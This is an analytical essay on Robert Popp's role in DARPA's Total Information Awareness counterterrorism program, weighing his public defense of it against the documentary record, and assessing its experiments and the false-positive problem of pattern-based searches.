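# Robert Popp and the Defense of Total Information Awareness

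## What was the Information Awareness Office, and what did Robert Popp do there?

The Information Awareness Office (IAO) was part of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and developed information technology to use against terrorists. DARPA pays for research for the US Department of Defense, and other agencies take over and run the projects that work. DARPA set up the IAO in January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks, and the office no longer existed by the end of 2003. Its central program, Total Information Awareness (TIA), joined the office's separate tools into one prototype network for intelligence analysts. Robert Popp, an electrical engineer, was deputy director of the office and deputy manager of TIA.

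TIA was based on the idea that people preparing an attack have to buy tickets, pay for training, acquire materials and talk to one another, and that these acts leave records. The Department of Defense's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes the intended procedure. A "red team" of experienced analysts would invent plots against the United States and work out which transactions each plot required. Other analysts would search databases for that combination of transactions, then pass their competing explanations to policy staff, who would weigh the options. The databases were at first ones the government already held. DARPA also wanted to know whether records outside government, such as airline reservations, would help, and this second line of research made the program notorious. The department told Congress that for this research it used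 synthetic records of about 10 million imaginary people, with simulated plots hidden among them.

The office's director was John Poindexter, a retired admiral with a doctorate in physics who had been President Reagan's national security adviser. His government career had ended with the Iran-Contra affair, in which White House staff used money from arms sales to Iran to support rebels in Nicaragua. A jury convicted him in 1990 on several felony counts. An appeals court overturned the convictions a year later because, as Government Executive's *Lightning Rod* (2004) explains, he had testified to Congress under immunity and prosecutors could not use that testimony against him. From 1996 he worked as a contractor on Genoa, a DARPA project on tools for making decisions in a crisis, managed by his friend Brian Sharkey. In 1999 Sharkey gave a conference talk called "Total Information Awareness",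 according to Government Executive's *Total Information Awareness official responds to criticism*. On October 15, 2001, Poindexter pitched a full program called "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism" to DARPA's director, Tony Tether. Tether agreed to fund it if Poindexter returned to government to run it.

### Popp's career

Popp earned bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at Boston University and a doctorate in electrical engineering at the University of Connecticut. He then worked for two defense research contractors. At Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), an early computer-networking firm, he was a senior scientist and ran DARPA projects. At ALPHATECH, a software company, he was principal scientist, program manager and director of business development. He was also a visiting scientist at the Air Force laboratory in Rome, New York, a regular DARPA contractor. Sharkey had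 also worked at BBN, as a manager, and ALPHATECH became the prime contractor for one of the IAO's database programs. Critics called DARPA an old boys' network, though Government Executive pointed out that few scientists in the country had the necessary expertise.

Popp's biographies don't date his government posts, so their order has to be inferred. NSI's *Robert Popp*, the biography on his present company's site, lists five years in government, one in the Office of the Secretary of Defense as Assistant Deputy Under Secretary for Advanced Systems and Concepts, and four at DARPA as deputy director of the Information Exploitation Office and of the IAO. The University of Connecticut's *Robert L. Popp*, which dates from his time at the IAO, places the Pentagon post before the IAO and omits the Information Exploitation Office. DARPA's *Total Information Awareness (TIA) System* (2002), a web page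 that the Internet Archive saved on August 17, 2002, already lists him as TIA's deputy program manager. He was still deputy director of the IAO in July 2003.

Popp therefore most likely spent a year at the Pentagon around 2001, worked at the IAO from 2002 until it closed, and then worked at the Information Exploitation Office until about 2005 or 2006. The last step is an inference, based on the fact that a four-year stay at DARPA beginning with the IAO would have continued for about two years after that office closed. The Information Exploitation Office existed by January 2003, so he could have held the two DARPA posts in some other arrangement.

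By late 2006, when Popp and Poindexter published their defense of the program in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, Popp had left government for National Security Innovations (NSI). He is the founder and chief executive of NSI, a federal contractor that applies social science and data analysis to national security problems.

### Components and integration

The IAO was one of eight technical offices at DARPA. Each of its programs had a manager, who contracted most of the work out to universities, companies and government laboratories. DARPA moved several existing programs into the IAO from other offices and added new ones. TIA was meant to make the products of the other programs work together.

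The Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, separated the two kinds of spending in March 2003. The figures below are selected from its report *Total Information Awareness Programs*.

| Program | What it was meant to produce | Request for fiscal 2003 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| TIDES, EARS and related language programs | Software to transcribe foreign speech and to translate and summarize foreign text | 22.1 |
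| Human Identification at a Distance | Recognition of people from afar by face, body and movement | 14.5 |
| Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery | Software to pick people, places and events out of text and find the links among them | 14.0 |
| Genisys | A way to query many separate databases as if they were one | 11.0 |
| Genoa and Genoa II | Tools that help teams of analysts and decision-makers reason together | 7.0 |
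| TIA | Integration of the components into one prototype | 10.0 |
| Whole office, including programs not listed here | | 137.5 |

Suppose an agency holds a recording in Arabic. The language programs would transcribe the speech and translate it into English. Link discovery would extract the names and show who was connected to whom. Genisys would let an analyst check those names against other agencies' databases without knowing how each one was built, and Genoa II would give analysts in several agencies a shared space to debate what the findings meant. TIA had to make each stage's output usable by the next, install the combined system, and collect users' complaints.

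In May 2003 the Department of Defense stressed that Genisys would leave the databases where they were and would not create a new "megadatabase." Nine months earlier, however, DARPA had said on its web page that TIA would design "architectures for a large-scale counter-terrorism database" and find ways to fill it.

The department planned to spend $53.75 million on TIA itself over fiscal years 2003 to 2005 ($9.2 million, then $20 million, then $24.5 million), excluding the component programs. The Congressional Research Service put requests for the whole office at about $477 million over the same three years, nearly nine times as much. Public accounts of the cost differed so widely because people defined TIA differently. Under Secretary Pete Aldridge counted only the integration work when he said that TIA would cost $10 million in 2003, while the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign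 group, counted the component programs and arrived at $112 million. Tether regarded everything in the office as a TIA program, and Popp seems to have used the broader definition too. In October 2002, Federal Computer Week's *DARPA developing info awareness* reported, he put the office's budget at about $150 million and said that a "significant amount" was going to the TIA system, which is hard to reconcile with $10 million for integration alone.

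### The TIA network

The integration took place on the TIA network, a classified test network where intelligence agencies could try the tools on their own data. Poindexter set it up in February 2002, according to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels*. It was a virtual private network, a closed channel over one of the Defense Department's existing classified networks. DARPA had permission to run experimental software on it.

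The main node was at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, in an operations center of the Army's Intelligence and Security Command (INSCOM). INSCOM was building the center at about the time DARPA created the IAO, and the two began working together. Other agencies joined by installing their own nodes, which were desktop computers in their offices connected directly to the network. DARPA supplied and installed the software, trained the users and recorded their feedback. Each participating agency supplied the analysts, rooms and data, and was limited to data it could already use under existing law. By May 2003, nine agencies and commands had agreed to take part, including the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The NSA joined after Poindexter met its director, Michael Hayden, in late 2002.

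Agencies with nodes on the network could try out software and also merge and cross-check one another's intelligence. They could open its "entity databases", which were highly classified files on known or suspected terrorists and the people, places and activities linked to them. The network also carried a collection of simulated intelligence reports, nicknamed "Ali Baba", so that users could test tools on material like their own.

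Every three months the team ran an experiment with a set goal, such as building an entity database or testing tools that uncover aliases. Poindexter, a keen sailor, had the periods named after winds: Mistral, Sirocco, Rafale, Noreaster. The network started with seven users and had 250 a year later. By August 2003 it had 320 users across 23 nodes. Over its life, participants tested at least four dozen tools on real intelligence data.

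Popp later explained why the office used the network. He said a company with a promising product would normally face "an arduous one- or two-year process" before an intelligence agency accredited it for use, while the network could put it through the same process in a few months. "We wanted to kick around these various technologies to see their utility," he told Government Executive. The permission to run experimental software supports his account of how the network could speed up the process. However, the time saved is his own estimate, and he gave no example of a tool that reached an agency sooner because of the network.

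The growth in users is evidence of interest in the network but weak evidence that the tools worked. The Department of Defense nevertheless called the participation of the nine organizations its most significant measure of future potential. The growth also shows that testing had become hard to separate from operations. Analysts used the network to study data from detainees captured in Afghanistan and to assess Iraqi weapons, and interrogators at Guantanamo Bay brought their reports to it. The office acknowledged in one of its own rules that DARPA staff and contractors analyzed real data on real problems during experiments, but it left the agencies to judge whether the results had intelligence value.

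### What Popp himself did

The best written evidence of Popp's duties is a set of five directives bearing Poindexter's name, dated April 7, 2003, which the department attached to its report to Congress. Each assigns a task to "my deputy, Dr. Robert Popp". He was to run yearly intelligence oversight training for everyone working at a test node, and to administer the policies on data about US persons, synthetic data, written agreements with partner agencies, and resources that other agencies supplied. In effect, Poindexter made him the program's compliance officer. However, the directives came 14 months after the network started, the printed copies are still marked "draft", and they don't show how Popp carried out these duties.

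According to the University of Connecticut, Popp also helped the director oversee the office's programs and looked for technologies that could fill gaps. He spoke for the office well before the controversy. Route Fifty's *DARPA seeks 'total information awareness'* reported that he presented its programs at a biometrics conference in September 2002. A month later, he told another audience that DARPA had received more than 170 proposals for TIA and was funding the most relevant ones.

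Popp also designed the office's logo, which did not help the office. The journalist Shane Harris, author of *The Watchers*, a history of these programs, tells the story in We Love DC's *‘Watch The Watcher’*. Popp was unhappy with an artist's drafts. When his secretary brought him change from buying his lunch, he noticed the eye and pyramid on the back of a dollar bill. The eye could stand for I, the pyramid for A and a globe for O. Poindexter approved the design, and the office's seal showed an eye atop a pyramid, looking over the Earth.

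Popp administered the program and, from early 2003, spoke for it in public. Sharkey and Poindexter had the idea for TIA, and Poindexter persuaded DARPA to take it on, founded the network, and recruited agencies to it. Individual program managers ran the component research; Doug Dyer, for instance, led the work on privacy. When Popp says "we" about the network, he is speaking as second in command, and not every decision the office made should be attributed to him.

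### From Safire's column to the transfer

- November 14, 2002: The New York Times published "You Are a Suspect", a column by William Safire that the Center for Public Integrity's *Total information awareness* (2002) called "startling". Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld then barred Poindexter from speaking in public, and the task of answering critics fell to Popp.
- February 2003: The Wyden amendment, named after Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, became law as part of a spending bill. It required a detailed report on TIA within 90 days, on pain of losing the money, and restricted where agencies could deploy the technology.
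- May 20, 2003: The Defense Department delivered the report and renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness. Northouse (2006) notes that the critics were "unappeased".
- Late July 2003: The press discovered that the office was studying a futures market in which analysts would bet on likely attacks. The program was no secret, since the May report had listed it, but the outcry was immediate.
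- August 2003: The Pentagon forced Poindexter to resign. *Terrorism and Technology* dates his departure to August 12.
- September 2003: Congress ended TIA's funding in the defense budget. DARPA also dissolved the IAO, as CSO (2004) recorded.

The same legislation still allowed agencies to spend classified intelligence money on "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counter-terrorism foreign intelligence". In late 2003 the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a research body housed at NSA headquarters, took over parts of TIA. National Journal (2006) traced two of them through contract documents and internal e-mails. The core prototype, which the consulting firm Hicks & Associates was building under a $19 million contract, became "Basketball". Sharkey, by then an executive at the firm, announced the new name to his subcontractors. Genoa II became "Topsail". Basketball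 was fully funded until at least September 2004. Topsail won a further $3.7 million contract in October 2005, but a few months later the Air Force laboratory that administered it said it was being canceled for lack of money.

The test network also moved, under the name Research Development and Experimental Collaboration. By December 2004 the NSA had at least 15 nodes on it. ARDA dropped the privacy research. When National Journal asked Popp in 2006 about the NSA's eavesdropping inside the United States, he said that the agency had not used TIA tools for it as part of his research, but on whether it had used them separately, he said, "I can't speak to that."

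## How did Popp defend the program in public, and does the record support him?

Popp's public defense depended on distinguishing what DARPA was doing from what the government might later do. He argued that DARPA was not spying on anyone, because it gave tools to agencies that already held intelligence data and used invented records for its own research. The documents largely support his account of DARPA's conduct, but they offer less support for what he said about who would use the finished system, what records it might reach, and why Congress closed the program.

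### The first replies

Popp began answering critics before the end of 2002. In an interview reported in Government Executive's *Counterterrorism project assailed by lawmakers, privacy advocates* (2002), he said that DARPA had not decided which technologies the system would include, was testing some components on fictional data, and would not build a working version itself. A month earlier, a Federal Computer Week article that drew on Popp had described parts of the system as already operational. Both statements can be true, since analysts were trying early tools on the test network while the final design was still undecided.

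In December he gave a fuller answer to Harris (2002), in *Critics Say Defense 'Total Information Awareness' Impractical*. He said DARPA was using fictional or legally obtained data and would finish its research in about three years, then share the plans with interested agencies. Harris listed the CIA, the FBI, the Homeland Security Department and the NSA as the likely recipients.

Government Executive nevertheless described its January 2003 interviews with Popp as the first reply to the opposition by any DARPA official, though they were at most the first long one. Popp said that critics had misread the program's goals and technology. Experts would write templates of likely attacks that would direct the system to perhaps dozens of databases instead of thousands. The magazine reported that the system would scan private and public databases for things like credit card purchases and airline reservations.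 Six months later, Popp answered "Correct" when an interviewer suggested that TIA was not scanning databases.

### Two lines of work

Popp explained the apparent contradiction in that later interview, Technology Review's *Total Information Overload* (2003). He said that TIA had an operational line and a research line, and that the public had confused them.

The operational line started from the belief that the government already held the data it needed. Two of the 19 hijackers in the September 11 attacks had been on a government watch list, and the CIA and FBI were also looking for them, but the agencies kept this information in separate databases. DARPA developed the TIA network to address this problem.

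The research line started from the opposite belief, that some of the necessary data lay outside government. DARPA wanted to know whether a plot's transactions left a signature that software could detect among ordinary activity, and which databases would contain it. It would then estimate how much government access to more of those records would improve counterterrorism and how it would affect privacy. If the improvement was large, Congress, policymakers and the public would decide whether to change the law. The government did not normally have such records, so DARPA simulated them.

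On this account Popp did not contradict himself. He denied that DARPA was searching commercial records in 2003, whereas the research concerned whether some other agency should search them later. He was also franker than DARPA's director, Tether. In *Statement of Jay Stanley* (2003), Stanley, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), compared DARPA's statements for the Pentagon's outside advisory committee. Tether told Congress in May 2003 that he didn't think DARPA had ever said it would use transaction data held by private companies, but Poindexter had said in August 2002 that the "transaction space" was a significant new source that needed to be mined. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) notes that private organizations held most of the databases in question. Popp acknowledged in July that the transactions would probably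 span private databases.

Popp's denial still left out a good deal. He said that DARPA was not developing technology to scan databases "surreptitiously", or to mine transactional data on citizens in ways "prohibited by law". But the Department of Defense told Congress in its May 2003 report that few statutes, if any, flatly barred the government from obtaining information, and that most set procedures for getting it. The department expected that agencies using TIA might need records such as airline reservations, and it asked for no new legislation. It also said that the existing procedures might rule out TIA searches of some kinds of data.

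This weakens Popp's assurance that Americans' privacy would not change unless Congress changed the law. Under the rules of 2003, an agency could have used the tools on many commercial records. Stanley argued that it could get almost all of them by buying or asking for them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected in its *Review of May 20 Report on Total Information Awareness* that privacy law was full of loopholes, that new technology was widening them, and that Congress had loosened the law since September 11. The EFF also pointed out that the department's list of laws that might restrain TIA included the USA PATRIOT Act, which had expanded surveillance powers. Popp was right that rules, not technical difficulty, should limit what government does with data, but his argument reassures only people who think the rules were adequate.

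The research also went beyond simulation. The department's schedule for 2003 to 2005 included exploring ways to analyze "new data sources". DARPA also paid the Potomac Institute, a policy research group, to review what databases and electronic transaction records were available and whether the government could properly use them, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003). Neither activity involved collecting anyone's records, but both prepared for the possibility that an agency would later do so.

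### Surveillance, dossiers and data

In July 2003, Popp said, "TIA is not a domestic surveillance capability." The Inspector General's audit contains no evidence that DARPA watched anyone, but it shows that senior officials expected the technology to be used inside the United States. Aldridge had told reporters that if TIA proved useful, the Defense Department would give it to intelligence and law enforcement agencies to help in "their battle against domestic terrorism". The assistant secretary for homeland defense told senators much the same at his confirmation hearing. A DARPA briefing chart placed a law enforcement community beside the foreign intelligence community and described a war on two fronts, at home and abroad.

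In July Popp named only the Defense Department and the intelligence community as users. By then the Wyden amendment blocked deployment for domestic purposes, and Popp promised to comply with it. Stanley said that program officials, whom he did not name, had admitted to the ACLU that they wanted the restriction on using TIA against Americans overturned.

Tether replied to the auditors that DARPA was not developing a system for domestic law enforcement. He said DARPA had acknowledged in two public documents that police might use TIA, and that any such use would need approval from Congress and other authorities. This is a fair answer to anyone who accused DARPA of hiding the possibility, but it does not address the auditors' complaint that DARPA foresaw police use and did not plan for its effect on privacy.

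The record better supports the denial about dossiers. The department had assured Congress that it would not build a central database. EFF called this a "red herring", because Genisys was meant to make separate databases work like a single one. The TIA network did carry files on terrorism suspects and people linked to them. The office also evidently expected to encounter data about US persons, since it had a directive on handling it, but this is far short of keeping a file on every citizen.

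Popp also said that TIA used only lawfully obtained intelligence or synthetic data. EFF answered that lawfully obtained data could include real data about Americans, and concluded from the directives that TIA was testing its tools on such data. EFF stated this inference as fact. The directives make it likely, but they don't establish whose records the analysts used.

In June 2006 Popp gave an example of how much the category could include. He told Government Executive that analysts had run interrogation reports from Guantanamo Bay through TIA's link-analysis tools, which chart connections between people. Interrogators had concluded that some of the detainees were not terrorists, and the team used the reports on those men as a nonterrorist baseline for tuning the software. This doesn't contradict his 2003 statement, but it means that TIA used the records of real people whom the government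 considered innocent of terrorism.

The auditors reported no privacy violation, which gives Popp limited support. The Pentagon's director of defense research and engineering asked them to conclude that TIA had not violated privacy policy, but they replied only that their report did not assert any violation. They had interviewed officials and read laws, contracts and statements of work, but did not list inspecting the data on the network among their methods.

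### Oversight and planning for privacy

When Technology Review asked about oversight, Popp could point to an internal board of senior officials and an outside advisory committee, but the auditors found that the Pentagon had created them only after Congress and the public objected. The under secretary for acquisition had approved TIA without requiring DARPA to involve the department's privacy, policy or legal experts. He later chaired the internal board, which first met in February 2003, about a year after the IAO opened.

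Nextgov's *Oversight bringing TIA into check* (2003) reported that at the outside committee's first public meeting, every member favored continuing the program with conditions on privacy and oversight. Michael Wynne, the acting under secretary, was more critical of DARPA than the members were. He said that its "vision exceeded their grasp" and that its engineers were not versed in writing the procedures such work needed. The committee had until March 2004 to report, but Congress closed the program first.

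The auditors also looked for privacy requirements in the agreements to develop TIA's architecture. Three contracts did not require the contractor to deliver any work on privacy. A fourth agreement included one such task, for a subcontractor. DARPA officials said that the standard privacy clause was unnecessary because the contractors used only lawful or synthetic data. DARPA was paying for privacy research elsewhere, with $13.8 million planned for its main privacy program over three years, but the three contracts did not oblige anyone to do the work needed to fit its results into the prototype.

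DARPA also did not carry out a privacy impact assessment, a written account of how an agency will build privacy protection into a new system. The auditors accepted that the law did not require one, because it exempted intelligence systems and the White House budget office had not yet issued its guidance. They thought DARPA should have done one anyway, because it expected police to use TIA and because tools were moving into operational use while it was still developing them. They warned that without such planning, the department might pay for systems that would need expensive changes before it could deploy them.

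Tether wanted the auditors to state more clearly that no assessment was required, but agreed that a police agency adopting TIA would have to do one. The research director accepted the auditors' recommendations to do an assessment before research resumed and to have an official oversee privacy. But he argued that the two boards already did equivalent work during the research stage. That argument applies only to the period after February 2003. Popp also overstated the safeguards. Asked whether any were built into TIA, he said "Yes-many", then described techniques that DARPA was still exploring.

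EFF and the ACLU had a wider complaint about the May report. The department discussed hackers and misuse by insiders, but EFF found almost nothing on the harm that authorized use might do. It asked how someone an analyst wrongly considered suspicious would find out, or clear their name. The department had written that TIA raised no particular concern about accuracy, since bad data would be a problem however the government searched it. In the ACLU's *Pentagon Releases Report on Cyber-Surveillance System's Privacy Threat* (2003), Lisa Dean of the conservative Free Congress Foundation also asked what recourse such a person would have. Popp did not address this question in his July interview. After the program closed, he told Erwin, in *Data-mining guru calls for privacy protection*, that the government should do more to avoid violating privacy rights.

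### "Distortions and misunderstandings"

In December 2003 Popp, still at DARPA as special assistant to the director for strategic matters, spoke at an event sponsored by the Potomac Institute, a former DARPA contractor. According to Government Executive's *Defense official defends idea of data mining*, he blamed TIA's end on "lots of distortions and misunderstandings". He said others had been able to distort the work because DARPA had been "extremely public" about it.

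Safire's column is good evidence for Popp's defense. Democracy Now!'s *The Pentagon's Total Information Awareness* (2002) quotes the column's warning that Americans could lose their freedom "in the next few weeks" if Poindexter got the power he sought. Safire tied this danger to the Homeland Security Act, but Government Executive's *Tech Insider* (2002) found no reference to TIA or the IAO in the legislation Congress passed. The research was also years from completion.

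But people objected to TIA before Safire wrote about it, for reasons unrelated to his mistake. Government Executive's *Terrorist-tracking tools* (September 2002) described an office developing ways to mine private communications and commercial transactions, and quoted several privacy advocates who were worried by these aims, which Poindexter had announced himself.

DARPA added to the confusion. Wynne said it had been marketing its programs "as broader than they were". According to ASIS International's *Digging Deeper into Data Mining* (2004), the outside committee eventually called TIA "a flawed effort to achieve worthwhile ends" and criticized how unclearly and inconsistently it had been described. Stanley noted that after the outcry DARPA changed the logo, its website graphics and the program's name. He could not tell whether officials had changed their goals, described the same goals differently,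 or been misunderstood from the start.

DARPA could reasonably be described as "extremely public" in mid-2002, when Poindexter and Popp were giving talks about the program. By January 2003 officials were saying little, and DARPA was facing a lawsuit for refusing to release records. Popp partly conceded the point, saying in July that the office "should have been" more outspoken with the public and Congress, and in December that he would have been "much more public" when the distortions began. Researchers on the program agreed, telling the outside committee that TIA had ended largely because DARPA failed to explain the program's uses and safeguards, according to Nextgov's *DARPA ignored privacy concerns* (2003).

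An accurate explanation given earlier could have corrected Safire's error about the legislation, but it would also have confirmed that DARPA was studying government searches of private records, so it would not have satisfied people who opposed such searches.

### The NSA and TIA's tools

Popp became more careful when reporters asked about the NSA. His answer to National Journal in February 2006 covered only his own research. In June he went a little further, telling Government Executive that "NSA is a big place" and that he did not know whether it was using the successor to the TIA network for its domestic program. He added that TIA's tools were "the same sorts of tools" that the program could use for analysis, and that he found such use plausible.

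Two former officials told the magazine that the NSA had tried TIA's tools, and one said the tools crashed when NSA researchers ran their data through them. Other sources said these tests took place outside the network, which suggested that Poindexter's staff did not know about them. The sources were anonymous, and the documents the magazine cited did not identify the tools the NSA had examined. If the sources were right, Popp was wise to speak only for his own research.

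Their account also shows a weakness in his 2003 assurance to the public that agencies were trying TIA's tools on data they held lawfully. The NSA was one of those agencies, and it was also secretly collecting large amounts of phone and internet data. Hayden later conceded that this program was not the kind of surveillance envisioned in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The documents National Journal obtained don't show the NSA using TIA tools in that program, but Popp was vouching for the conduct of agencies whose secret work he may not have known about.

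## Did Popp show that the technology could find terrorists?

Popp's experiments suggested that software could help analysts work faster and sort records about people already in custody. None tested whether it could find a plot nobody knew about, which was the purpose of TIA's most disputed searches.

### The signature hypothesis

In their 2006 article, Popp and Poindexter restate the premise behind TIA that a plot needs people, whose transactions leave records in government and company databases. Together these records form what they call a signature, a set of clues that analysts could in principle detect.

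The article presents this as a hypothesis and names three difficulties. Analysts would have to imagine the signatures of many possible plots. They would then have to find those signatures among everyone else's transactions before an attack, without violating the privacy of people unconnected to terrorism.

The September 11 attacks support the claim that plotters leave records. Hijackers used their own names and shared apartments, phone numbers and credit cards, according to *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute that opposes pattern searches. The National Research Council also thought it reasonable to expect that plotters might leave "tracks" or "signatures" in databases, but said software could not find them automatically.

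Terrorists are hard to find this way because most of the transactions are ordinary. In 2004, Popp and several colleagues gave the example of buying explosives, choosing a location and receiving outside money for the purchase. Each can be legitimate, and a demolition company might do all three. Software would have to find all three activities, connect them to the same people, and tell those people apart from the demolition company.

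### Two kinds of query

A subject-based query starts from a known suspect and looks for linked people, places and events. Before the attacks, the FBI was already seeking two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. They had lived together in San Diego, where al-Hazmi was listed in the phone book. Al-Hazmi had also bought his plane ticket with the same Visa card as another hijacker. Jonas and Harper argue that a private investigator could easily have found the two men and that their connections could have led to others.

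Popp and Poindexter also favored this kind of query, and noted that police had long used it under established rules. But it can't find a cell whose members have no recorded link to a known terrorist. To find such cells, they proposed pattern-based queries, which start from a model of a plot and search for anyone whose records fit it.

Red teams and other experts write an attack template, a scenario for a particular target and method. Analysts turn its steps into a computer model, feed search results back into the model, and refine the query. Government Executive gave the example of a template for September 11, in which hijackers use civil aircraft to destroy an office building. The search might cover airline tickets, hotel reservations, visa applications and bank transfers. Popp said that TIA would rank its findings as possible, likely or certain terrorist activity.

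He hoped that about 20 percent of the templates would provide 80 percent of the value. The data-mining newsletter KDnuggets (2002) reported that the program also aimed for its patterns to cover 90 percent of all previously known foreign terrorist attacks. This would measure how well the templates described past attacks, so a system could meet the goal and still miss every new kind of attack.

Popp and Poindexter called their method "data analysis" and denied that it was data mining. A retailer's software looks for statistical regularities across a whole database, often treats each customer as independent, and can work from a sample. A search for terrorists involves finding a rare pattern among linked people, and a sample might leave out the link that matters. The search also starts from a suspect or a template, while commercial software has no such starting point.

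These are real technical differences, but the program's own research was less clearly separated from data mining. Jonas and Harper point to passages in the Defense Department's May 2003 report about software that would learn patterns automatically, and Popp's 2004 paper also described learning patterns from examples. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Senate testimony defending such research, Taipale (2007) joked that, as with pornography, everyone could oppose data mining as long as they got to define it. Renaming the research doesn't show whether the searches would work.

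### The three experiments

In the best documented experiment, analysts had to assess the threat that Al Qaeda's weapons of mass destruction posed to several American cities. They worked with classified intelligence, foreign news and Associated Press reports. They had a program for sharing files between agencies, a tool for setting out hypotheses and the evidence for each, software that searched foreign speech by sound, and tools for charting links.

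Analysts normally spent 7 percent of their time on analysis and most of the rest gathering material. With the tools, they spent 58 percent of their time on analysis. Half the usual number of analysts produced five reports in the time one report normally took, and preparing the news material took 76 hours instead of 330.

These are large gains in speed, but Popp's accounts include no independent grading of the reports. The 2004 paper describes the 7 percent baseline as typical, so the figure may not come from a trial in which similar analysts answered the same question without the tools.

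The rise from 7 to 58 percent is also less impressive than it sounds. If half the analysts wrote five reports in the time of one, each report took a tenth of the usual labor. Analysis took 58 percent of that tenth, or 5.8 percent of the labor a report used to take, compared with 7 percent before. If all the figures describe the same work, the team did about four times as much analysis overall but slightly less for each report.

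The second experiment used reports from hundreds of interrogation sessions at Guantanamo Bay. The software charted connections, matched aliases and looked for groups. A Bayesian classifier, a program that estimates probabilities from labeled examples, then compared detainees of unknown status with men whom officials had labeled terrorists or nonterrorists. It ranked the unknown detainees by how closely they resembled the men in each category.

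Popp and Poindexter reported that the detainees classified as likely terrorists "were in fact terrorists", and that nobody had found a nonterrorist among them. They acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal and came from conversations with the analysts who had done the work. They did not report how many detainees there were, the error rate, or how many terrorists the classifier had missed.

Officials at Guantanamo also supplied the "ground truth" about who was a terrorist. The experiment could therefore show only that the software's labels matched the officials' labels. If they had mislabeled a man, the software would have learned from the mistake, and repeating it would have counted as a correct answer.

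The tools may still have been useful. According to the article, they exposed inconsistencies in detainees' stories and suggested questions for later interviews. But everyone in the data was already in custody, and Popp and Poindexter cited the work as an example of subject-based queries, so it is evidence for the method that their critics accepted.

In the third experiment, analysts had to forecast instability in two Southeast Asian countries. Software sorted 1,236,300 documents and fed the results into a model of rebel activity. The article estimated that reading all the documents, at 12 minutes each, would take 117 person-years, while using the software would take 0.05 person-years, plus 0.76 for the initial set-up. At $100,000 per person-year, it estimated a saving of $11,695,141.

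That figure appears to leave out the set-up. Subtracting 0.05 from 117 gives 116.95 person-years, or about $11.695 million. Subtracting the other 0.76 too reduces the saving to about $11.62 million. According to the article, 280 people could read the documents in six months, but 234 people could do 117 person-years of work in that time.

The choice of comparison is a bigger problem than these errors. An agency without the software would probably search the documents and read a selection rather than pay people to read more than a million of them in full. The article reports the cost of processing the documents, but not whether the forecasts were correct.

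To test the signature hypothesis, researchers would hide plots among realistic records and give the data to people who did not know what the plots were. The researchers would then count the plots found, the plots missed and the innocent people flagged. DARPA's research on synthetic data could have supported such a test, but neither of Popp's articles reports a result from one. Even a good result would not have shown that real plots resembled the simulated ones.

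Popp and Poindexter wrote that it was unrealistic to draw conclusions before the research was complete. This is a reasonable argument for continuing the research, but it applies to favorable conclusions too.

### False positives

Terrorists are so rare that even an accurate search can flag far more innocent people than plotters. In an invented example, a country has 300 million people, of whom 1,000 are plotting attacks. A search flags 90 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. A second and third search, equally accurate, then examine only the people the previous search flagged.

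| Search | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Plotters as a share of those flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One stage | 900 | about 3,000,000 | 0.03% |
| Three stages with independent errors | 729 | about 300 | 71% |
| Three stages with identical errors | 900 | about 3,000,000 | 0.03% |

If the errors are independent, a person wrongly flagged at one stage is no more likely than anyone else to be wrongly flagged at the next. Each stage then removes 99 percent of the remaining innocent people. It also misses a tenth of the remaining plotters, so 271 of the 1,000 escape. If the stages make the same mistakes, the later ones remove almost nobody.

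Real systems would fall between these cases. If an innocent person flagged at the first stage had a 50 percent chance of being flagged at each later stage, about 750,000 innocent people would still be on the list after the third.

In January 2003, Popp told Government Executive that the idea that false positives would impair TIA was a "red herring". He said the program would not define normal behavior and look for people who deviated from it, because the templates would narrow the search to a few dozen databases.

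This did not answer the objection. The calculation is the same whether the pattern comes from an expert or from statistics. A template can reduce false positives if few innocent people match it, but Popp gave no error rate for any template. Searching fewer databases doesn't necessarily mean searching fewer people, since a single airline reservation system can hold records on millions of travelers.

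By 2006 Popp had a better answer to the problem of false positives. He and Poindexter called them "a legitimate concern" and proposed refining each query in stages. Human analysts would review the results, and identities would stay hidden until a legal authority approved their release. They compared the process to hunting submarines, where operators rule out false signals step by step.

Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, had already tested a version of this idea in a simulation, with funding from DARPA's link-discovery program. They created 1,000 groups of five imaginary people and made 2 percent of the groups terrorist cells. The first search gave each person a score, which tended to be higher for terrorists. The second averaged each person's score with those of the people linked to them. This usually raised a terrorist's low score and lowered an innocent person's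 unusually high one, because the innocent person's associates usually had low scores. The second search was more accurate at every threshold for suspicion the researchers set.

The simulation shows that the simplest version of the false-positive objection is incomplete. But Jensen and colleagues said their model was illustrative and could not prove that a real system would work. They also noted that, even by extremely high estimates, fewer than one in 10,000 people in the United States are potential terrorists. Their simulated population contained 200 times that proportion, so its results can't be used to estimate how many innocent people a national search would flag for each plotter.

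Their method also depends on links between terrorists, so it gives almost no advantage against a person acting alone. It assumes that the first search's mistakes are unrelated to who is linked to whom, which the researchers thought was almost certainly false in many cases. Members of an innocent family or club may share misleading characteristics. The second search would then find several suspicious people connected to one another and wrongly count those links as further evidence against them.

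Bad records can cause the same problem. The National Research Council warned that matching files from different databases can merge two people's information into one record. Every later stage that uses that record will have the same error. Human review helps only when the reviewer has separate evidence that could show the match is wrong.

Some critics also assumed that errors were independent when this helped their argument. The public policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, told Congress that monthly searches with a 0.1 percent error rate could wrongly identify as many as 3 million citizens a year. Jensen and colleagues replied that this estimate assumed the searches would flag largely different people each month. If they kept flagging the same people, the annual total could be as little as a tenth of that.

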